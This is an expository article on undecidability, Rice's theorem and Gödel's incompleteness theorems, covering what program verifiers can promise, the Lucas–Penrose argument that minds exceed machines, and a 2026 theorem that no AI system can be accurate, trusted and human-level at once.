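# Computability limits on AI capability and on verifying AI systems

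## What undecidability says and what it means to verify a program

Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve, given as much time and memory as it needs. Its best-known results are negative. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic settles every arithmetical question. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that some yes-or-no questions have no general method of solution. In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly every question one might ask about the behaviour of computer programs.

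Some writers conclude from these theorems that there is a limit to how intelligent a machine can become; an old example is the argument from Gödel's theorem that no machine can equal a human mind. Others conclude that nobody can establish that an advanced AI system is safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a strong version of this second argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claiming that provable, lasting safety is impossible in a genuinely general system for the same reasons that the halting problem is unsolvable, and that better engineering will not help. Both kinds of argument depend on conditions in the theorems that are easy to leave out of a summary.

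### Turing machines and decidable questions

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and squared paper. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At each step it reads one square. The content of that square and the current state determine what the machine writes there, which way it moves, and which state it enters next. The program is the finite table of these rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a two-state example that fills a blank tape with 010101 and so on. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and enters state 1. Modern versions add a state in which the machine halts. Turing did not need one because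 he wanted his machines to print the digits of a real number forever.

A Turing machine has an endless tape and no limit on its number of steps, so if no Turing machine can do a job, no physical computer can do it either. Positive results are weaker, since a computable function may still need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could compute by following explicit rules. The thesis has no proof, because "following explicit rules" is an informal notion, but nobody has found a counterexample.

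A rule table is a finite piece of text, so one machine's table can serve as another machine's input. Turing encoded each table as a whole number, then designed a universal machine that takes any machine's number and imitates that machine step by step. A laptop applies the same principle when it runs whatever software its owner installs. A language or device is Turing-complete if, given unlimited memory, it could imitate any Turing machine.

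A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is decidable if a single program answers it correctly, in finite time, in every case. For example, "Is this number prime?" is decidable. A question is undecidable if no such program exists. These terms do not apply to a single case. For one program and one input, either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" correctly answers whether the first program halts, even if nobody knows which. A lookup table can answer any finite list of cases. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) explains in its glossary that the halting result does not mean that nobody can ever predict whether a program will halt, only that no method does so for every program.

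Some undecidable questions are semi-decidable, meaning that some program confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run for ever when the answer is "no". Halting is the standard example. Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, but if it never stops, no amount of waiting will establish that. If both the "yes" and the "no" answers to a question can be confirmed in finite time, the question is decidable, because one can run the two procedures side by side until one of them reports. Since halting is undecidable, no general procedure can confirm that programs run for ever.

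### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. To prove it undecidable, suppose that someone has written a program `halts` which always finishes and is always right. Then anyone could write the short program `contrary` underneath it:

```
halts(p, x):
    return TRUE if program p stops on input x
    return FALSE if program p runs forever on input x

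contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) = TRUE then loop forever
    else stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts(contrary, contrary)` returns TRUE and stops if it returns FALSE. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains all the real numbers. The diagonal is that of a table with every program down the side and their texts along the top in the same order, where each cell records whether the program in that row stops on the text in that column. On each program's text, `contrary` does the opposite of what that program does, so it differs from every row at the diagonal, even though the table is supposed to include every program.

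For any real halting predictor, however good, the same construction produces a specific program, `contrary`, on which the predictor gives a wrong answer or none. If the predictor is never wrong, it gives no answer for `contrary`, which then runs forever waiting for the predictor to return. Anyone who knows that the predictor is never wrong can therefore work out that `contrary` never halts. A programmer can add this case to the predictor by hand, but the construction then produces a new program on which the modified predictor fails.

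Turing's 1936 paper contains the idea in a different form. He showed that it is undecidable whether a machine goes on printing digits forever, and then that it is undecidable whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. A short programmer's version of the halting proof became popular after Christopher Strachey published one in 1965. Although no program can decide halting in every case, a program can check the proof of this. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) gave a theorem-proving program definitions and intermediate steps, and it checked the argument for programs written in LISP.

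### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends beyond halting to every property of programs that is semantic and non-trivial. A property is semantic if it depends only on which output a program gives for each input, with "runs for ever" counted as a possible result. Two programs that agree on every input then either both have the property or both lack it. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. For any semantic, non-trivial property, no program can take an arbitrary program in a Turing-complete language and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether it has that property.

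| Question about an arbitrary Turing machine | Does Rice's theorem cover it? | Is it decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an input on which it outputs a number above 100? | Yes | No |
| Does it have fewer than 100 states? | No; this is a fact about the rule table | Yes, by counting |
| Does it stop within 1,000 steps on a blank tape? | No; machines with identical outputs can differ in speed | Yes, by running it for 1,000 steps |
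| Does it ever print the symbol 0, even as rough work? | No; rough work need not show in the output | No, by Turing's 1936 proof |

As the last row shows, a question can lie outside Rice's theorem and be undecidable all the same.

Careless statements of the theorem usually lose the word "semantic". Alfonseca and colleagues word it as a result about any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, and in that form it is false, since anyone can count states. (Their main proof, which turns a detector of harmful programs into a solver of the halting problem, does not depend on the slip.)

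The condition about arbitrary programs matters more in practice, because the same question may be decidable for a restricted class of programs. It may still be intractable, meaning that the time or memory needed grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists results of both sorts. Non-trivial properties of sufficiently expressive general programs are undecidable. Simple properties of a common type of neural network are NP-complete to verify, which means that a program can always find the answer, but every known method takes, in the worst case, a time that grows very fast with the size of the network. A faster computer may help a good deal with verifying these networks, but it can't make an undecidable property decidable.

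### Gödel's theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference, precise enough that a program can check whether a given text is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states the two theorems roughly as follows. The first is that any consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency, though the standard proofs of this theorem require slightly more arithmetic.

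Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows from the halting problem by a short argument, which Trevisan (2015) sets out for students in *Notes on Unprovable Statements*. Suppose a formal system can express "program p stops on input x" for every p and x, proves nothing false, and can prove or disprove every statement of this form. A program could then solve the halting problem by checking all possible texts, shortest first, until it found a proof that p stops on x or a proof that p does not. No program can solve the halting problem, so some true statement about whether a program stops has no proof in the system. Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, points out that the missing proofs all concern programs that run for ever, because when a program does stop, the record of its run amounts to a proof that it stops.

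Avigad derives the second theorem from a program m that searches for a proof that m never stops, and stops if it finds one. If the system contained such a proof, m would find it and stop. The system could verify that m stops, so it would prove both a statement and its negation. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof, and m never stops. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside the system. If a consistent system could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that m never stops, which is the proof it cannot contain.

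Neither theorem describes truths that are unprovable in any absolute sense. A statement without a proof in one system has a proof in another, if only because it can be added as an axiom. Some useful theories are also too weak for the theorems to apply. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete and decidable, and so is the elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations. Gumbau Mezquita infers from the first theorem that some AI systems could be safe without their safety being provable in the verifier's formal system. The inference is fair for programs in general, but it gives no reason to think that any particular AI system's safety is unprovable, and engineers can choose designs with a proof in mind.

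### What a verifier can promise

To verify a program is to prove that it has a stated property on every input in a stated range. The exact statement of the property is the specification. "Never outputs a number above 100" is precise enough to be a specification, but "never harms anybody" must first be turned into conditions on what the program does. If nobody can do that, verification fails regardless of any limits on computability. Alfonseca and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the control rules are already written in a precise programming language.

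In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato define a verifier as a program that takes another program and a specification, always finishes, and answers either "true" or "don't know". A verifier is sound if it answers "true" only for programs that meet the specification, and complete if it answers "true" for all such programs. Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A verifier that always answers "don't know" is sound, and one that always answers "true" is complete.

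No verifier for arbitrary programs can be sound, complete and certain to finish if the property it checks is semantic and non-trivial. A sound verifier returns "true" only for programs that have the property, and a complete one returns "true" for every program that has it. If a verifier did both and always finished, "don't know" would mean "no", and the verifier would decide a property that Rice's theorem shows is undecidable. Cousot and colleagues prove a general form of this result, in which the only exceptions are the trivial properties.

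Suppose the specification is "never outputs a number above 100". A tester runs the program on a thousand inputs, with a time limit on each run, and approves it if no number above 100 appears. This procedure always finishes and approves every program that meets the specification, but it is unsound because it also approves a program that violates the specification only on an untested input.

Allowing a verifier to run forever on some programs is enough for some properties but not others. Such a verifier can confirm that a program stops on a given input by running it until it stops. But it cannot confirm every program that satisfies "never outputs a number above 100". Running a program on more and more inputs for more and more steps will eventually find any violation. If a verifier could also eventually confirm every program that has no violation, running the two searches side by side would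 decide whether a given program has a violation, which is undecidable. Many safety requirements have this form, that something never happens. For them, a sound verifier of arbitrary programs must be incomplete, however long it runs.

Verifiers therefore usually give up completeness. Such a verifier abstains on some correct programs, and if it reports these abstentions as warnings, they are false alarms. It must abstain on infinitely many correct programs, because if there were only finitely many, adding a table of them would make it complete. How many of these programs anyone would want to run is a practical question outside the scope of Rice's theorem. *Program Analysis*, a university course (Oh, 2026), has a slightly different triangle, with soundness, completeness and automation at the corners. This suggests the option of giving up automation instead, so that a person supplies the idea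 that the verifier could not find.

The word "sound" means different things in different fields. Smaragdakis (2016) pointed out that people who analyse programs by running them typically call a tool sound if all its warnings are real, whereas those who analyse the program's text call it sound if it misses no bug. He added that analyses that are sound for a simplified model of a programming language are typically not sound for the full language, so a tool described as sound may offer a weaker guarantee than the word suggests.

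A verifier's limits are limits on what one program can determine about other programs. How well a machine performs its tasks, with some errors and refusals allowed, is a separate question from what anyone can prove about what it will do. A chess program can beat every human player although nobody has proved that it will never lose, and a program that prints 0 and stops is easy to verify but useless. Undecidability bears directly on what can be proved. It limits performance only when the task is to answer every case of an undecidable question without ever being wrong or abstaining.

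## The argument from Gödel's theorem that no machine can equal a human mind

Anyone who knows that a halting predictor is never wrong can work out that its `contrary` runs forever, although the predictor gives no answer. Some philosophers and mathematicians take this to suggest that people can do something no machine can.

Turing was already answering this argument in 1948. In *Intelligent Machinery*, he listed among the reasons people gave for doubting machine intelligence that any given machine must fail to settle some mathematical questions, whereas human intelligence "seems to be able to find methods of ever-increasing power" (quoted in Sieg (2020), *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*). Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called this the "mathematical objection". He imagined an interrogator describing a machine to a computer with unlimited memory and asking,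 yes or no, whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question. The interrogator can choose a machine so closely related to the computer that the computer answers wrongly or never answers. (Like `contrary`, the chosen machine might consult the computer about its own behaviour and then do the opposite of what the computer predicts.) People who press the objection add that the human intellect has no such limitation.

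### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in his 1951 Gibbs lecture. He compared the truths of arithmetic with the statements that human mathematicians could prove if their lifespan, memory and attention were unlimited.

1. Everything that these idealised mathematicians can prove is true.
2. No machine lists all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods. (Such a machine would solve the halting problem.)
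3. Suppose that some machine lists exactly the arithmetical statements that the mathematicians can prove. Its list leaves out some truth. The mathematicians cannot prove this truth, and they cannot disprove it either, because they prove nothing false.
4. Therefore either no machine can match the mathematicians, or there are arithmetical problems that no human being could ever solve.

Both halves of the conclusion could be true. Each unsolvable problem would have the simple form of deciding whether a certain polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, stresses that Gödel was sure that the mind surpasses every machine and can solve every such problem, but did not think he had proved either claim.

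Logicians have since made the disjunction precise. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) describes a formal system that William Reinhardt, Peter Koellner and others developed. The system adds to arithmetic a symbol for "the idealised mind can know that". Under its axioms, this mind knows the truths of logic, draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows, knows only truths, and knows that it knows them. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of this system. The claim that the mind is a machine has three versions of different strength, and the results differ between them.

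| Claim about the idealised mind | Result in the formal system |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what the mind can know | No contradiction follows (Reinhardt) |
| The mind can know that some machine does this | No contradiction follows (Carlson) |
| The mind can know, of one particular machine, that it does this | Contradiction (Reinhardt) |

So a perfect reasoner of this kind could be a machine, and could know that it was one, but could not know which machine it was. The logician Emil Post had reached a similar position by 1941. He had been attracted to the idea that a mathematician can always outdo a machine, but decided that the argument for it shows only that people cannot build a machine that does all the thinking they can.

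### Lucas's argument and Penrose's first version

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued for the stronger conclusion that Gödel had held back from. Krajewski reconstructs his argument in roughly these steps.

1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system S, whose theorems are the statements that the machine produces as true.
2. A machine equal to the human mind must be able to do elementary arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem applies to S.
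3. If S is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G, an arithmetical statement that is true exactly when S does not prove it. If S is inconsistent, the machine is no model of the mind.
4. A human being can see that G is true.
5. Therefore the machine is not equal to the mind, and the same goes for every other machine.

An obvious response is to add G to the machine's axioms. Lucas replied that this makes a different machine, with a new Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. He claims only that each machine cannot prove at least one truth that a person can see, so the new theorems that AI systems prove are not evidence against his claim.

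The physicist and mathematician Roger Penrose gave a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Turing's theorem in place of Gödel's.

1. Suppose that mathematicians find out which programs run forever by following a procedure A, which stops only when it has established that a given program never stops on a given input.
2. A is sound, so it never reaches this verdict about a program that does stop.
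3. Let c be a version of `contrary` built from A: given any program's text, it stops only if A establishes that the program never stops on that text. As with `contrary`, c runs forever on its own text, and A never establishes that it does.
4. Mathematicians who know that A is sound can follow this reasoning, so they know that c runs forever.
5. Therefore A is not the procedure that mathematicians follow.

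### What Gödel's theorem supplies

Few critics dispute that a machine corresponds to a formal system if one ignores limits of time and memory. Ignoring these limits affects the argument, because one person's lifetime output is finite and, as David Boyer pointed out in 1983, a lookup table could reproduce it. Lucas answered that the question is what a living person could still go on to do, and most participants in the debate have accepted this idealisation.

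The weak step in the argument is the claim that a human being can see that G is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that if S is consistent, then G is true. The logician Solomon Feferman notes in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that ordinary arithmetic proves this conditional and its converse. A machine that can do ordinary arithmetic can therefore prove the conditional about its own system. To conclude that G is true, a person must also know that S is consistent, which Gödel's theorem does not establish.

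Examining a system from outside is often not enough to tell whether it is consistent. The consistency of New Foundations, a set theory proposed by the philosopher W. V. Quine, was still an open question when Krajewski used it as an example. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system that seemed sound to him but contained a contradiction. Anyone who called its Gödel sentence true would have been wrong, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its Gödel sentence, which is true only if the system does not prove it.

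Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared, and in print in 1960. Lucas's favourite of several replies was that the argument is a dialogue, in which an opponent puts forward a machine as a model of the mind and thereby vouches for its consistency. But a machine could also take the opponent's word for this and then derive G, just as Lucas does. Krajewski adds that no program can confirm, for every consistent machine, that it is consistent. Demanding that the opponent always get this right assumes that the opponent already has powers no machine has.

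Lucas also pointed out that people can prove a system consistent by using principles from outside it, as Gerhard Gentzen did for ordinary arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* raises the difficulty that those principles need to be consistent too, and that nobody can use principles from outside all of their own reasoning. Lucas suggested that people may have to presuppose their own consistency to think at all. Even if they do, that presupposition could still be false.

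Krajewski has a more general result against Lucas. Suppose that someone has a computable method that, given any consistent machine, outputs an arithmetical statement which that machine does not prove. Because the method is computable, some machine produces exactly the collection of all statements that the method ever outputs. If this collection were consistent, the method would have to output a statement outside it, which is impossible because the collection contains all of the method's outputs. The collection is therefore inconsistent, and anyone who asserts all of it contradicts themselves. Lucas could reply that his method is not computable, but he would be assuming what he set out to prove, and the construction of Gödel sentences is in fact computable. He could also restrict himself to machines whose consistency he has good reason to believe in, but then he would show only that he can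 outdo those machines.

Even if a system is known to be consistent, it may not stay consistent as one Gödel sentence after another is added. Penrose wrote in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that adding its Gödel sentence to a consistent system always leaves it consistent. Feferman's counterexample is ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, this system is consistent, but its Gödel sentence implies that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, so adding that sentence produces a contradiction. Feferman found several such errors in the book but thought that Penrose could correct them without changing his main case.

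### Penrose's second version

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require inspecting a system and judging whether it is consistent. The philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed it in 1995, and Penrose endorsed it as his central argument. In Chalmers's version, a mathematician reasons about herself.

1. Suppose she knows that her mathematical reasoning is equivalent to a formal system F.
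2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that everything she establishes is true.
3. So she knows that F is sound, and that F′, which is F together with the statement "my reasoning is equivalent to F", is sound too.
4. So she knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ does not prove that sentence.
6. But on the supposition, F′ proves whatever she can establish. This is a contradiction, so her reasoning is not equivalent to F.

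As it stands, the argument shows at most that she cannot know that she is F. She could still be F. Chalmers mainly criticized the premise that she knows her own reasoning is sound. He argued that this premise leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that she is F. Let N be the sentence "She can never know N". If she knew N, she would know that she knew it, but she would also know what N states, that she can never know it. So if she is consistent, she can never know N, which means that N is true. She can follow this reasoning herself, so if she also knows that she is consistent, she knows N and contradicts herself. The contradiction in Penrose's argument may therefore come from the premise that she knows her reasoning is sound.

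Penrose replied in 1996 that it is enough to suppose that she is F, whether or not she knows it. He added that Chalmers's contradiction disappears if one considers only statements of the form "no number has this property". Krajewski rejects Penrose's reply. If she does not know that F describes her, she cannot infer anything about F from knowing that her own reasoning is sound, so step 3 fails.

Diagnoses other than Chalmers's are possible. In the formal system that Cheng describes, the idealised mind knows that whatever it knows is true, and no contradiction results, because the rules for the knowledge symbol do not allow a sentence like N. According to Krajewski, Koellner showed that counterparts of Lucas's argument and of both of Penrose's also fail in that system. The mind there does not know which machine it is.

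Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that a person might be equivalent to a program without being able to recognise it, because the program might be too complicated for anyone to understand. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help. Penrose thought it hardly credible that an obscure program lay behind mathematics, which people build from simple and obvious steps. Putnam objected in 1995 that Penrose had overlooked the possibility that people might have the complete text of the program and still be unable to tell what it does. Krajewski imagines robots that evolve over many generations until one of them, Luke, has exactly the mathematical abilities of Lucas. Human engineers could read Luke's program and not know whether it was consistent. Lucas says of Luke, "If he is consistent, his Gödel sentence is true," and Luke could say the same of Lucas.

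### The same test applied to people

Turing first replied in 1950 that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect is free of the limits of machines. He also replied that a person who finds a question that a machine gets wrong has beaten only that machine. There might be people cleverer than any given machine, and other machines cleverer still, but nobody could beat all machines at once.

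This second point is weaker than it looks, because Lucas does not need a single sentence that no machine can prove. He differs from every machine if, for each one, there is some sentence that he can see to be true and that the machine cannot prove. Whether he can find such a sentence for each machine, including those far too complicated for him to understand, depends on what he can know about consistency. The case against Lucas therefore rests mainly on Turing's first reply.

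In 1962 C. H. Whiteley illustrated how people might have a limit of the same kind with, in effect, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas could consistently assert it, it would be false. So either it is true and he cannot consistently assert it, or he can consistently assert a falsehood. Other people can assert it without difficulty, and so can a machine. The parallel with Gödel is loose, because "consistently assert" has no exact definition here and Gödel's sentence is about numbers. Still, nobody would conclude from Whiteley's sentence that Lucas is less intelligent than his colleagues, and it is hard to see why a machine's failure to prove one sentence about itself should be better evidence that the machine is less intelligent than a person.

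Critics who compare people with machines often run two replies together:

- **People are computable and consistent.** Gödel's theorem then applies to them as it applies to machines, and they cannot prove the Gödel sentence of the system that describes them. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) takes this line, granting that human mathematical reasoning, if one models it as a finite formal system, has the same limit as a language model.
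- **People are fallible.** What they assert over a lifetime includes mistakes and contradictions, so it is not the output of a consistent formal system. Gödel's theorem never applied to it, and seeing the truth of a Gödel sentence is no longer something that sets people apart.

The replies rest on opposite assumptions about human consistency, so they cannot both be true of the same body of statements. Lucas's argument fails whether or not people are consistent, although Krajewski observes that a defender of Lucas might take comfort from the critics' disagreement.

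Machines can be fallible too. Turing said in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", according to Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. Three years later he distinguished errors of functioning, where a machine does not do what its designers intended, from errors of conclusion, where it works perfectly but produces a false statement. A machine that generalises from past cases will sometimes make errors of conclusion. Putnam argued similarly against Penrose that mathematicians change their minds about what they have proved, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs that can do the same.

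Lucas did not accept that human mistakes matter in this way. Our inconsistencies, he wrote, are "mistakes rather than set policies", and we correct them when we notice them. He argued that a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. This last step is doubtful, because a machine may contain a contradiction for years without harm, as a large program may contain a bug in code it rarely runs. Penrose similarly set aside errors that mathematicians can correct and relied on what they find "unassailably" true. Drew McDermott replied with the case of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879 containing a mistake that nobody found until 1890.

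One can consider only what would survive unlimited correction. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) formalises Gödel's disjunction in this spirit, on the expectation that human knowledge as a whole converges on truth. But this idealised body of knowledge is no longer fallible, so the question of whether some computable process generates it arises again, and the first reply applies again.

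### What remains for someone who thinks minds are not computable

None of these criticisms shows that the mind is a machine. Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction. *Martin Davis* (2025), an overview of Davis's work, records that he, who believed the mind is a machine, also thought Gödel's theorem had "nothing decisive to contribute". Someone who thinks minds are not computable may be right, but needs a reason that does not already assume it.

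Mathematicians extend set theory by adopting stronger and stronger axioms about infinite sets, and Gödel thought they might do this by a systematic method that no machine could follow. As Sieg explains, Gödel admitted that nobody had yet turned such a method into a well-defined procedure. Turing agreed that mathematics needs more than following fixed rules, but he hoped to give machines the missing "initiative" by letting them learn and interact with their surroundings. If Gödel's method existed, the mathematical objection would succeed, but so far the method is only a conjecture.

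Penrose proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, and that a future physics would show these processes to be non-computable. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* notes that nobody knows whether nature contains any non-computable process in the required sense. Chalmers objected separately that quantum processes in microtubules explain conscious experience no better than computation does.

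The argument still appears in recent work. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) includes it in a classification of objections to the possibility of conscious digital computers. In the version given there, insightful people can recognise that many formal systems are consistent, although those systems cannot prove their own consistency. People probably can do this for many systems, but the argument requires them to do it for the particular system that describes them. Panigrahy and Sharan also draw on Gödel and Turing in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), but they say explicitly that they are not trying to show that people can out-reason AI systems.

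Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency if consistency is understood as David Hilbert understood it in the 1920s. Both sides of the debate had assumed that arithmetic could not do this. Artemov constructs a program that takes any sequence of formulas and produces a proof, within arithmetic, that the sequence does not derive a contradiction. Arithmetic also proves that the program always succeeds. It still does not prove the single statement "no sequence derives a contradiction", so Gödel's second theorem stands. Artemov considers that statement needlessly strong, because in arithmetic it covers more than the derivations people can actually write down. On this view, a machine can prove its own consistency, which removes the advantage that Lucas and Penrose claimed for humans.

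How much this damages them is debatable. Artemov concedes that a machine cannot prove the single statement, and Lucas's argument can be put entirely in terms of that statement. A trick program can also meet the formal conditions without giving any reason to believe that arithmetic is consistent. If it receives a derivation of a contradiction, it uses the contradiction to prove whatever it needs. Artemov rules this out by requiring an informal judgement that the proof rests on a genuine argument. Lucas might say that this judgement is exactly what people contribute. Artemov answers that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also needs an informal judgement, namely that the formula in question really expresses consistency.

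## A 2026 theorem on accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

The arguments of Lucas and Penrose depend on people knowing that a machine makes no mistakes, which Gödel's theorem does not establish. Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California make this assumption explicit and call it trust. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, which appeared at the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing in 2026, they prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time.

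### The definitions

Here, an AI system takes one instance of a task and either solves it or abstains. It may make random choices, so it might answer on some runs and abstain on others.

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer on any run. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A system is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- A system is human-level if it has at least some chance of solving every instance for which a human being has a provably correct solution. It does not have to supply a proof.

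Accuracy is a property of the system and does not depend on whether people trust it. People may trust a system because of a proof, a good track record or both, and they may be mistaken. A system may also be accurate without anyone being able to show that it is.

Under the third definition, a system that always abstains on one instance that somebody can solve is not human-level, even if it solves everything else. If "a human being" means anyone at all, no individual mathematician qualifies either. In an earlier version of the paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) called this property "AGI" and allowed that readers might prefer to think of it as superintelligence. They also called accuracy "safety", although a system that never makes a false claim can still do harm.

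### The Gödel program

The main task is to judge whether a given program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. The system, A, can answer "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Suppose first that A always finishes and makes no random choices. Someone who has A's code can write this program:

```
godel_program():
    if A(godel_program) = "well-behaved" then loop forever
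    else return 0
```

(A program can refer to its own text in this way. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees it.)

If A answers "well-behaved", the program loops forever and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so the program reaches its last line and stops, which makes it well-behaved. "Not well-behaved" would also be wrong, so A can only answer "don't know". A person who assumes that A is accurate can follow the same reasoning and conclude that `godel_program` is well-behaved.

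This simple version fails if A might run forever, because `godel_program` would then run forever too. The full construction is a program G that doesn't run A. Its two inputs are the text of a program P and a trace T, which is supposed to be a step-by-step record of A examining P.

1. G checks every step of T. If T is not a possible record of A examining P, G returns 0.
2. If T is a possible record but does not end in the answer "well-behaved", G returns 0.
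3. If T does end in "well-behaved", G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns P's output with the word "Not" in front.

If A is accurate, G is well-behaved. Steps 1 and 2 only read a finite record. Step 3 runs P only if A can judge that P stops on every input, and an accurate A is right about that.

Suppose that A calls G well-behaved on some run, and that we give G its own text and the record of that run. G reaches step 3, runs itself on the same two inputs, and returns the result with "Not" in front. G's output would then have to equal itself with an extra "Not" in front, which is impossible for a finite text. So an accurate A never calls G well-behaved. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* states this step for every A, but the proof works only if A is accurate. If A is not accurate, G may keep running itself and never produce an output. Then there is no contradiction,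 and A was wrong to call G well-behaved. This gap does not affect the theorem, which is about accurate systems.

The argument covers every possible record, so an accurate system that makes random choices has zero probability of giving the right answer. The argument also applies to any system A whose steps can be written as a program, not just to language models.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, the task of finding a series of moves from a starting state to a goal, or proving that there is none. They treat each step in a program's run as a move and a halted program as the goal. Any accurate system that makes no random choices must then abstain on some planning problem, even though people who trust the system have a short proof that no series of moves reaches the goal.

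### The version with a time limit

Whether a program stops within T steps is decidable, so here the theorem can only concern cost. In simplified form, the program is:

```
timed():
    if A(timed, T) = "does not stop within T steps" then return 0
    else loop forever
```

`timed` stops only if A answers that it does not stop within T steps. If it then stopped within T steps, A would be wrong. So anyone who trusts A knows that `timed` does not stop within T steps, and the proof is equally short whether T is a thousand or 10³⁰.

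`timed` needs only a small fixed number of steps, c, apart from running A. If A gave the correct answer in fewer than T − c steps, `timed` would stop before the limit, which would make that answer false. A must therefore abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps. For T = 10³⁰, a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 30,000 years.

This delay is unrelated to how hard the question is. The answer is false only if A gives it early. A could do nothing for T steps and then answer correctly, because `timed` would have spent those steps waiting for it.

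The same result holds for finding paths through a network of about T points, where a short program lists the neighbours of any point. An accurate system must abstain on some network of this kind unless it runs for nearly T steps, even though a proof of fixed length shows that no path leads from one given point to another. A corresponding result holds when a path does exist. If A always finishes within T steps, people who trust it can prove that a certain program stops within T + c steps, but A can never confirm this.

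### Harmful states and calibrated systems

The construction also works for properties other than stopping. Suppose a program is harmful if it ever enters one of a list of forbidden states. A program can run A on its own text, then do something harmful if A answers "harmless" and something harmless otherwise. An accurate A cannot call this program harmless, although it is. A must always finish and must never enter a forbidden state itself, since otherwise running A would make the program harmful. Under similar conditions, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* extends the result to every non-trivial semantic property. It also replaces accuracy with a weaker condition, calibration. If a calibrated system answers "halts" with some probability p above zero, the program's actual chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". For a program without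 random choices, this allows a wrong answer on up to a quarter of runs. Even so, for any calibrated system that always finishes, some program halts with probability at least 0.99, yet the system never answers "halts" for it. The program runs the system on the program's own text many times, and loops forever if "halts" seems to come up more than half the time.

This definition of calibration is still stricter than the usual one. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of all the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Here the condition applies to each program separately, so a system that is badly wrong about a single program is not calibrated.

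### A second machine and a trusted person

The person who solves `godel_program` relies on the premise that A is accurate, which A does not use. If A did use it, recognised its own code inside `godel_program` and reasoned as the person does, it would answer "well-behaved", the program would loop forever, and A would not be accurate. So an accurate system cannot act on this premise about itself. Löb's theorem makes this restriction precise for formal systems. As with a Gödel sentence, a machine can still prove that `godel_program` is well-behaved if A is accurate, but only the person goes on to conclude that it is well-behaved.

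If A is accurate, a second machine, B, can also solve the instance on which A abstains. B answers "well-behaved" for `godel_program` and copies A's answer for every other program, so B is accurate too. B's answer does not change what `godel_program` does, because that program runs A, not B. B could be the same language model as A, with a sentence added to its prompt stating that the copy of A inside the program is accurate. The theorem treats a model with a fixed prompt as one system, so B would still count as a different system from A.

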